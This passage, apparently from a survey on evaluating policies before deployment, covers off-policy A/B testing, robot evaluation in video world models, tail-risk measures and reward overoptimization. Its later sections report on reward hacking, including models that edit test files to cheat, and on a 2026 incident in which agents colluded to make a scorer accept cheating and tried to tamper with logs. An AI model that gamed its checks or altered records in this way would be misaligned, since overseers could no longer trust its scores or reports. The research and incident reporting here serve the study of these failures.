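The simulated comparison also left out most of the problems that make real logs unreliable, since the analyst knew the exact action probabilities and users' behaviour never changed. The samples were small, with at most 500 records in the main experiment on sample size, whereas real services often test on millions of users. The result is a good reason to analyse live tests differently, but it only weakly supports skipping them. It also concerns only which policy is better, so it does not support using the less precise offline value to check a cost limit.

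### Using the estimates to improve the live test

Konishi and colleagues use the shared errors to make live tests more accurate. They imagine a middle algorithm between A and B, estimate the difference between A and the middle from group A's data, and estimate the difference between the middle and B from group B's data. With the best choice of middle algorithm and *n* users in each group, the estimated gain of B over A is

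$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in A\cup B}\frac{\pi_B(a_i\mid x_i)-\pi_A(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_B(a_i\mid x_i)+\pi_A(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i .$$

If both policies choose an action equally often, it drops out of the sum because it cannot contribute to a difference between the policies. For the cart with *p* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.3, this lowers the live test's standard error from 0.061 to 0.028. In one of the video experiments, the method reached a 5% error rate with 100 to 200 records, while ordinary averages needed 350 to 400.

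Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, derived the same formula differently for single decisions and equal groups. They started from a live test of two identical policies, where the ordinary comparison still has random error but the formula gives exactly zero. In their simulations with equal groups, the formula reduced the variance 19-fold for similar policies and by about 12% for very different ones.

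The formula can also do worse than ordinary averages. For the cart with *p* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.8, its standard error is 0.10, compared with 0.057 for ordinary averages. Every move earns at least 1, and the weighting turns that constant reward into extra variation. Subtracting 1 from every reward beforehand reduces the standard error to 0.034 without changing the expected difference. The problem hardly arises in advertising, where most click rewards are zero.

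The benefit also shrinks over long trajectories, because even similar policies become less likely to agree on every step. Sakhi and colleagues tested trajectories of up to 32 steps, using action probabilities they had estimated from the data. The basic formula performed poorly on the longest trajectories because errors in the probabilities accumulated. A more cautious version, which relies less on the weights when they are likely to be wrong, beat ordinary averages at every length, but by much less on long trajectories.

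## Robot policies: simulated trials compared with physical trials

An online service can test a policy on thousands of users a day, but each trial on a physical robot occupies the machine and usually a person, who resets the objects and records the result. Robotics researchers would therefore like to run most trials in a simulator. In 2025 and 2026, several groups compared simulated results with physical ones.

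Robot trials often end in plain success or failure. If success counts as a return of 1 and failure as 0, with no discounting, the policy's value is its probability of success:

$$J(\pi)=1\times\Pr(\text{success})+0\times\Pr(\text{failure}).$$

The observed success rate is then the average return over the trials. Like any policy value, it applies only to the conditions of the test, such as the mix of objects, starting positions and lighting.

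### What a few physical trials establish

Most robotics studies report success rates from about 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the standard-error formula gives a 95% interval of 77% to 103%, which includes impossible values. The exact Clopper-Pearson method avoids this and gives 68% to 99%. Its lower limit is the success rate at which 18 or more successes would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper limit is the rate at which 18 or fewer would. The results are therefore consistent with a robot that fails anywhere from about once in three attempts to about once in a hundred.

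Suppose a policy passes only if the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is at least 80%. With 20 trials, it must succeed in every one, which a policy with a true success rate of 90% does 12% of the time. With 100 trials, it needs at least 87 successes, and the same policy passes 88% of the time. To compare two policies, a tester needs about 200 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 80% and 90%.

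Rare failures need even more trials. If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound *u* on the failure rate satisfies

$$(1-u)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy succeeds in all 20 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 with at most one. Even a policy with a true failure rate of 0.5% would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

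*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier robot study in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work, or 2.4 minutes each. At that rate, 299 trials take 12 hours, and the tester has to repeat them for each new version of the policy.

### A video model in place of the robot

A conventional simulator calculates the movement of objects from three-dimensional models, which engineers have to build and adjust for each scene. A video world model learns from recordings to generate the camera images directly. A simulated trial then works as follows:

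1. The trial starts with a real image from each of the robot's cameras.
2. The policy receives the images and an instruction, and chooses the next short series of movements.
3. The world model generates the images that those movements would produce.
4. The policy receives the generated images and chooses again, until the time runs out.
5. A person or an automatic judge watches the video and scores it.

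The loop is the same as in the simulator for language-model agents, except that it uses images instead of web pages, and errors can build up in the same way. Ma and colleagues found that general-purpose video models often produced plausible footage at first, but over 40 seconds the viewpoint drifted or objects changed into something else.

A simulated video can look good without being accurate. Ma and colleagues had people rate whether simulated trials ended the same way as the matching physical ones, and models with steadier backgrounds tended to get worse ratings (a correlation of −0.45). A model that generates a still picture, for example, keeps the background perfectly steady but shows nothing the robot does.

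### Four comparisons with physical robots

Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo to test versions of its Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). Jeon, Ye and colleagues (*RoboWorld*, 2026) tested publicly available policies from RoboArena, where a network of evaluators compares policies on physical robots. Tu, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, 2026) also used RoboArena to test their model, HF-WM. Wang, Syed and colleagues (*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, 2026) trained a small model for each task on robot recordings that took one person about six hours to collect.

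| Simulator | Policies | Trials | How simulated trials were scored | Agreement with physical results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | 8 versions of one policy | 80 combinations of scene and instruction per policy | By people, as success or failure | Accurate ranking, success rates too low |
| RoboWorld | 8 | 4,186 simulated trials in total | By GPT-4o, from 0 to 5 | Correlation 0.989 |
| Interactive World Simulator | 4 types, at several stages of training | 20 starting set-ups for each of 4 tasks | By progress on the task, such as pieces swept into a tray | Strong correlation, scores slightly too high on 3 tasks |
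| HF-WM | 6 | 90 sessions per policy | By GPT-5, as success or failure | Correlation 0.983, average error 2.4 percentage points |

All four studies used physical robots for the comparison, and the Veo study ran more than 1,600 physical trials in total. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reports a correlation of 0.99 between success rates in its world model and in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator. This is evidence that one simulator can predict another, but if LIBERO gets the friction of a mug wrong, a world model that agrees with it will be wrong too.

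HF-WM has the most precise published figures, but its test is the least relevant to a decision before deployment. Tu and colleagues gave the model the first image of each session and the actions the policy had chosen. The policy never reacted to a generated image, so step 4 of the loop was missing. To repeat this test with a new policy, an owner would first have to run the policy elsewhere to obtain its actions. Actions recorded on a physical robot can also reveal the outcome, since a robot that drops an object may reach for it again.

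The 2.4-point error is the average difference between the simulated success rates and the rates observed in the same 90 sessions. Because 90 sessions are a small sample, those observed rates can differ from a policy's true success rate by about 10 points.

In RoboWorld, the policies reacted to the generated images, and each simulated trial shared only its starting conditions with a physical one. This is the more useful kind of test for choosing which policies to try on a robot. The 4,186 simulated trials took 100 hours on one advanced chip. The same number of physical trials, at 2.4 minutes each, would take about 167 hours of human work.

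### Testing unfamiliar and dangerous situations

A video model can also be used to test policies in scenes that nobody has set up. Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to change the background, add a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or replace the object the robot had to handle. They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and ran five of the policies in them. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would lower its success rate the least and an unfamiliar object would lower it the most. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.86, although it is based on only four kinds of change.

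Jeon and colleagues edited their starting images to look like places such as a spacecraft, a mine and a nuclear facility. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, and the team concludes that the simulator could reliably evaluate policies before deployment in such places. The evidence doesn't support that, because the leaderboard comes from RoboArena's own test sites and nobody ran the robots in the new places. The policies may rank in the same order in a mine, but a world model that changed the scenery and left out the dust and poor light would also give a high correlation.

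Simulation is more convincing as a way to find dangerous behaviour. In the Veo simulator, a robot told "Quick, grab the red block!" touched a person's hand, and a robot told to close a laptop did so with scissors lying on it. Choromanski and colleagues reproduced both failures on a physical robot with props. One confirmed failure of this kind can be enough to reject a policy. Finding no failures in simulation is much weaker evidence that a policy is safe, since the simulator may not reproduce the failures that matter.

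### Why a good ranking does not justify a pass mark

These studies report the Pearson correlation, which equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or height. It is therefore unaffected by a constant error, such as the 0.5 that the earlier method added to every value, or by a proportional one. For example, a simulator that multiplies every success rate by 0.8 has a perfect correlation with reality, but a policy that succeeds in 90% of physical trials would score 72% in simulation and fail a test that requires 80%.

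Published simulators have erred in both directions. The Veo simulator's success rates were lower than those in physical trials, perhaps partly because it handles contact with small objects poorly. In one video, an extra object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was holding something else. A minimum score for deployment, applied to the simulator's raw estimates, would tend to exclude good policies. The Interactive World Simulator's scores were slightly too high on three of four tasks, so a minimum applied to them would tend to admit policies that fall just short of it.

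World models may overestimate a policy's value because they are trained on robot recordings that consist mostly of successful demonstrations, with few examples of failed grasps. Tu and colleagues found that other models predicted failed trials less accurately than successful ones and tended to generate images resembling success. To counter this, they altered the actions in successful recordings and trained HF-WM to generate plausible consequences of the altered actions.

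A line fitted to earlier policies' simulated and physical results can correct the simulated estimate for a new policy, if the simulator makes the same kind of error on that policy. A policy that grips objects in an unusual way may lie far from the line. The line is also uncertain when it is fitted to so few policies. HF-WM's correlation of 0.983, from six policies, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.85 to 0.998 by the Fisher transformation.

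RoboWorld's correlation can't be used to set a pass mark, because neither of the scores it compares is a success rate. The scoring gives partial credit, including 3 points out of 5 if the generated object falls apart when the robot touches it. Jeon and colleagues designed the scale this way so that a policy would not get a zero for the world model's mistakes. When they used plain success rates instead, the correlation fell from 0.989 to 0.901 (95% interval roughly 0.54 to 0.98). Partial credit improves the ranking but makes the score harder to interpret as a probability of success.

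### Mistakes by the judge

An automatic judge can give even a perfect video the wrong score. Jeon and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores on about 100 videos, and GPT-4o's were about one point higher on average. It sometimes reported success or near success when almost nothing had changed in the video. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of 13 automatic judges for robot tasks. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77.

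Suppose a judge is right about 77% of successes and 77% of failures. If the true success rate is *p*, the judge reports

$$0.77p+0.23(1-p)=0.23+0.54p .$$

A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 72% of the time, and one that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 28% of the time. With enough trials, the ranking of policies and the correlation between apparent and true success rates would both be perfect, but no policy could meet a required success rate of 80%.

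Training a judge for the task helps. Ma and colleagues trained one to rate simulated trials on a four-level scale, and it gave the same rating as people on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and was within one level on 99.2%. However, two ratings one level apart in the middle of the scale disagree about whether the simulated outcome matched the physical one, because the top two levels mean that it did and the bottom two mean that it did not.

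### SureSim: correcting the simulator with physical trials

Badithela and colleagues developed SureSim to estimate an absolute success rate from an imperfect simulator. A tester draws many set-ups at random from the conditions of interest, runs the policy in simulation on all of them, and also runs it on a physical robot for a small random selection. The simplest version of the estimate is

$$\hat J=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j'+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i).$$

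Here $F_j'$ is the simulated score on each of the *N* set-ups tested only in simulation. For the *n* set-ups tested both ways, $Y_i$ is the physical score and $F_i$ is the simulated one. The second average measures and removes the simulator's error. OTROPE corrects automatic chatbot judges similarly, but SureSim needs no weights because the tester chooses the paired set-ups at random.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 other set-ups, each tested both ways, it succeeds 90% of the time on the physical robot and 72% in simulation. The simulator is 18 points too low on these 50 set-ups, and adding this difference to 70% gives a corrected estimate of 88%. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the simulator is, because the two simulated success rates cancel on average.

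SureSim also computes a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. The simplest version computes one interval for each average and adds them. A more efficient version treats all the set-ups as one sample, which avoids dividing the error probability between two intervals.

The method's benefit depends on the variance of the estimate:

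$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat J)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-F)}{n}.$$

More simulated trials shrink only the first term, and the second shrinks only with more physical trials, so even unlimited simulation can't make the interval arbitrarily narrow. An estimate from physical trials alone has a variance of Var(*Y*)/*n*, so SureSim can improve on it only if the differences *Y* − *F* vary less than the physical scores. If the physical and simulated scores have equal variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

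This correlation measures whether the simulator predicts which set-ups are difficult for one policy, while the correlations in the table compare whole policies. A simulator could give every policy the right success rate but place the failures at random among the set-ups. Its correlation would then be perfect across policies but zero across set-ups, and SureSim would gain nothing from it.

### When the correction saves trials

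Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a physics simulator and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Their first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled the other objects. They gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp, and averaged each object's score over five starting positions. The correlation between physical and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 objects tested both physically and in simulation, and 700 tested only in simulation, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim reached that width with over 25% fewer physical trials than physical testing alone would have needed.

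The second policy was π0, a general-purpose policy that had been adapted to seven objects. The researchers placed each object at one of four starting positions. The correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.59, and SureSim reduced the number of physical trials needed by just over 20%.

They then left out the fourth position, which was harder than the others both in simulation and on the robot. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and no version of SureSim beat physical trials alone. The simulator had correctly predicted that the fourth position was harder, but it could not predict the smaller differences between objects at the easy positions. Its usefulness for evaluating the same policy therefore depended on the set of test conditions.

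A tester may not know in advance how closely simulated and physical results correlate, but running both methods and reporting the narrower interval would break the guarantee. One version of SureSim preserves the guarantee by assigning three-quarters of the error probability to the combined estimate and a quarter to the physical trials alone.

The guarantee also requires all the set-ups to come from the same distribution, which was only approximately true in the experiments. The physical objects came from the researchers' own collection, and the extra simulated objects came from public libraries of digital models, filtered to resemble the physical ones. If the extra objects were easier to grasp, the estimate would be too high, and the paired trials would not reveal the error.

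SureSim is least helpful for confirming that failures are very rare. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of physical trials and 5% of simulated trials, and the two kinds of failure occur on unrelated set-ups. The differences *Y* − *F* then have nearly six times the variance of the physical results, mostly because of the simulator's false failures. When both failure rates are low, simulation reduces the variance only if more than about half of the simulated failures also happen in the matching physical trials. Without a simulator that accurate, an owner who needs to confirm a failure rate below 1% still has to run about 300 physical trials without a failure.

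## What an accurate value estimate can still miss

Even if the cart's owner knew J(π) exactly, deploying the policy could be a mistake. J(π) is an average, it counts only the rewards somebody chose to record, and it applies to one environment. A deployment gate therefore needs some checks that a better estimator cannot provide.

### Rare disasters

One policy earns a reward of 3 on every run, while another earns 4 on 99% of runs and loses 96 on the other 1%. Both have a value of 3, since 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 96 = 3, so both pass a gate that requires a value above 2.4.

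*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) tells them apart. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs, and a formula in *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (2023) makes it easy to compute:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_b\left(b-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b-R,\,0)\big]\right).$$

The best *b* is the return that separates the worst runs from the others. The steady policy's CVaR is 3 for every α. For the risky policy, *b* is 4 and the CVaR is 4 − 1/α when α is at least 1%.

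| Share of runs (worst first) | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the policy value) | 3 | 3 |
| 25% | 3 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | −6 |
| 5% | 3 | −16 |
| 1% | 3 | −96 |

If the gate also requires a CVaR of at least 0 over the worst 5% of runs, the risky policy fails. Over the worst half of runs, its CVaR is 2 and it would pass, so the tail fraction α should not be much larger than the frequency of the disasters that matter. Unlike CVaR, a limit on the chance of a violation does not distinguish a loss of 96 from a loss of 9,600.

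The test in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) runs each policy for 100 episodes and requires the average of the ten highest costs to be within the cost limit. In the 175 runs of *BCPPO* (2026), a comparison of safe learning methods, mean cost and CVaR (the average of the highest costs) moved together in some cases, but not closely enough for one to replace the other.

CVaR is also harder to estimate than an average. The risky policy has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a disaster, in which case its estimated CVaR would be 4, better than the steady policy's. The gate for business software agents in *READY or Not* (2026) therefore tests a confidence bound instead of the estimate, and its users must fix the tail share and the tolerance before seeing the results. Such a bound requires many runs. Suppose every test run earned 4 and the owner knows that no run can lose more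 than 96. To show with 95% confidence that the CVaR over the worst 5% is at least 0, the owner must show that disasters occur in at most 0.2% of runs, which takes about 1,500 runs without one. Without a known limit on how much a single run can lose, no number of good runs is enough to show this.

To estimate CVaR from another policy's log, the analyst should reweight how often each return occurs. Weighting the returns themselves corrects only the mean, as *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) points out. In the two-move cart's log, the weighted returns are 0.78, 4.69 and 25. Their average of 3.0 is correct, but the candidate never earns 0.78 or 25. Runs that return 2 make up 64% of the log and have a weight of 0.39, so they make up 25% of the candidate's runs. Doing this for every return gives the whole distribution, from which the analyst can calculate the CVaR. The error bound in *Distributional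 Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* is proportional to 1/α and to one over the square root of the log's size, so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% takes 100 times as much data for the same bound.

### Proxy rewards and true rewards

The sepsis policies that withheld treatment looked good because the records made their value estimates too high. A policy can also look good when its estimate is accurate, if the reward doesn't match what the designers want. Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they train on a *proxy reward*, such as clicks in place of satisfaction. Raising the proxy at the expense of the true reward is usually called *reward hacking*.

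In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in simulators of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes and an Atari game, and also scored them on the true reward. For five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable, and in four cases it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. Small neural networks learned to merge a car onto a highway, but larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast and left the car's passengers stuck. A perfect estimate of the proxy's value would have ranked the larger networks first.

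Language models gave researchers a way to measure this more finely. A *reward model* is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for people as the "gold" reward, trained smaller proxies on its choices, and optimised against the proxies. One method was *best-of-n*, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold reward followed

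$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where α and β are fitted constants (this α is unrelated to the tail share). The gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers fitted the curve on up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula, which also fits methods that train no separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

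How far a developer can safely optimise depends on how much preference data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a ceiling on the gain in true reward for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

Here *K* is the KL limit, *M* the number of comparisons, *p* the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, and σ the standard deviation of the true reward. If *p* is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the part of the ceiling that depends on the data by only 38%. The KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a limit looser than that does not raise the maximum possible gain and gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

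The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward. A logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes the two, but it rules out gains in proportion to the data, which explained only 57.1%. The experiments reselected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train new policies, and the "true" reward was again a model's score.

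*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids that last weakness by using a task whose true reward is exact. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file with its answer and the file that tests the answer. The proxy is whether the test passes, and the true reward is whether the arithmetic solves the original problem. Of eight off-the-shelf models trained on the proxy, two learned to cheat. The researchers then gave the others preliminary training on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. After further training on the proxy, one of these models cheated on 96.3% of problems, so its value under the proxy was at least 0.963 even though it really solved at most 3.7% of them.

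### Does staying close to a trusted policy help?

Developers commonly try to prevent this by limiting how far a policy can move from a trusted one. The proofs that this works make different assumptions about the proxy's errors, and measure distance differently, from the proofs that it fails.

The positive result comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation *r* above zero over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. If Δ is the gain over the trusted policy, with each reward measured in its own standard deviations, then

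$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. To see why, split the proxy into *r* times the true reward plus √(1 − *r*²) times an uncorrelated error with a variance of 1. A policy at distance χ² can raise the average of that error by at most √χ², and subtracting this worst case gives the bound.

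With *r* = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.5 and χ² = 0.36, the true reward rises by at least 0.175 standard deviations. With χ² = 1, the bound falls to −0.125, which no longer rules out a loss. The owner can estimate *r* by having people score a sample of the trusted policy's decisions, and can use the bound as a test if they can also estimate χ².

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the negative result for KL divergence. If the proxy's error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward but almost no divergence from the trusted policy and no real improvement. For example, suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³ under the trusted policy, and the candidate differs only in producing such errors more often.

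| Error above | Chance under trusted policy | Chance under candidate | Gain in proxy | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | 150 | 0.003 | 10 billion |

The second candidate gains ten times as much proxy reward with a fiftieth of the KL divergence. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the first row's KL divergence would be about 5,000, and any sensible limit would exclude it.

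The two results differ because of the distance limit, not the correlation. A heavy-tailed error can be small enough on most responses for the proxy and the true reward to have a correlation of 0.95 under the trusted policy, and the counterexample still works. To rule it out, the distance limit must tightly restrict how much more common a policy can make rare, extreme errors. A KL limit does this only if the error is light-tailed, while a chi-squared limit needs only a finite variance, which the correlation already presupposes.

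Light tails limit how far the proxy can rise for a given KL divergence, but they don't guarantee that the true reward improves. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is also independent of the true reward, the true reward increases without limit as the KL penalty weakens. In their example without independence, the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but has a normally distributed error on mediocre ones, so the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre responses. They measured two open reward models and found mostly light tails, so they suspect that this kind of dependence explains the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early.

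Laidlaw and colleagues compared kinds of closeness in several simulators. The table shows the true reward, for which higher is better.

| | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Close in actions (KL) | Close in states and actions (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
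| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Both kinds of closeness prevented the collapse. But on the diabetes task, limiting only the actions gave no improvement over the trusted policy, because slightly smaller insulin doses at every step add up to very different glucose levels. The results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best penalty strength for each method using the true reward, which a developer with only a proxy could not do.

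In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the role of tails by training a chatbot on proxy scores raised to powers of up to 10, which keeps the scores in order but exaggerates the extremes. Under a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi divergences, a family that includes a version of chi-squared, it rose and levelled off. The heavy tails in this experiment were artificial, but a second experiment, in which the policy searched for meaningless text that fooled a reward model, gave the same pattern. Part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty, because the penalty coefficient was the same throughout and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than the KL divergence. The paper's theorem limits how far the proxy can rise but doesn't guarantee any true reward.

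### When a policy can change its own score

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in connection with a cybersecurity benchmark (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The evaluators METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that agents had worked together for days to make the scorer accept cheating and had tried to tamper with logs (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

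A faked return doesn't measure performance on the task, because the policy would have received the same score whatever it had done. If a policy fakes success on a share *q* of all runs and really succeeds on a share *s* of the others, the recorded success rate is *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*. A recorded rate of 90% could come from a policy that really succeeds on 90% of its runs and fakes none, or from one that fakes 90% and never really succeeds. More runs would make the estimate of the recorded rate more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two policies. Off-policy evaluation has the same problem if the log contains faked rewards, and a policy that can delete records of its costs can appear to meet any cost limit.

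The remedy is to compute the score where the policy cannot change it. Khalifa and colleagues could count the cases of cheating because they checked each answer against the original numbers and ignored the files the model had edited.

### Environments that change

An exact value can also go out of date. The cart's candidate policy averages 0.10 collisions per run when a fast move has a 10% chance of a collision. If the warehouse becomes busier and that chance rises to 15%, which no one could have learned from the old log, the policy will average 0.15 collisions per run, above the limit of 0.12.

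Monitoring after deployment can detect the change, but extra collisions happen while the data is being collected. The owner could bring back the baseline whenever a batch of runs averages more than 0.12 collisions per run. With batches of 100 runs, this rule gives a false alarm in about a fifth of batches and misses the change in about a quarter. With batches of 1,000, false alarms fall to about 2% and the rule almost always detects the change, but by then the busier warehouse has had about 50 extra collisions.

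The monitor should measure the outcome that matters, since a drop in the true reward may not appear in the proxy. In the traffic example, average speed rose while commuting times got worse. Pan and colleagues also caution that sudden changes in behaviour come with little warning, so a steady trend across earlier versions of a policy is weak evidence about the next one.

*Staged release* starts the candidate on a small share of runs and expands it only if the results pass a new test at each stage. This limits the number of runs exposed to an error that the first gate missed. Each stage still executes the policy, so the choice of candidates carries its own risk. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) scores an estimator by the policies it shortlists for live tests. The score is the best policy's gain over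 the baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the shortlisted policies' values. With a baseline of 2.4, a shortlist with values of 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8 scores about 7.3, and one with values of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 scores about 1.5. Both lists include a policy with a value of 3.0, but testing the second means also running a policy that is worse than the baseline.

A small deployment stage may not reveal changes that the deployment itself causes. Suppose workers get used to slow carts and step aside late, so the chance of a collision on a fast move rises from 10% to 15% as the candidate takes over the fleet. When the candidate runs on 1% of the carts, its cost value is 0.1005, which no realistic trial could distinguish from 0.10. The value rises to 0.125 at half the carts and 0.15 at all of them. The candidate exceeds its limit once it runs on more than 40% of the carts, so the owner has to repeat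 the cost test at each expansion and be ready to return to the previous stage.
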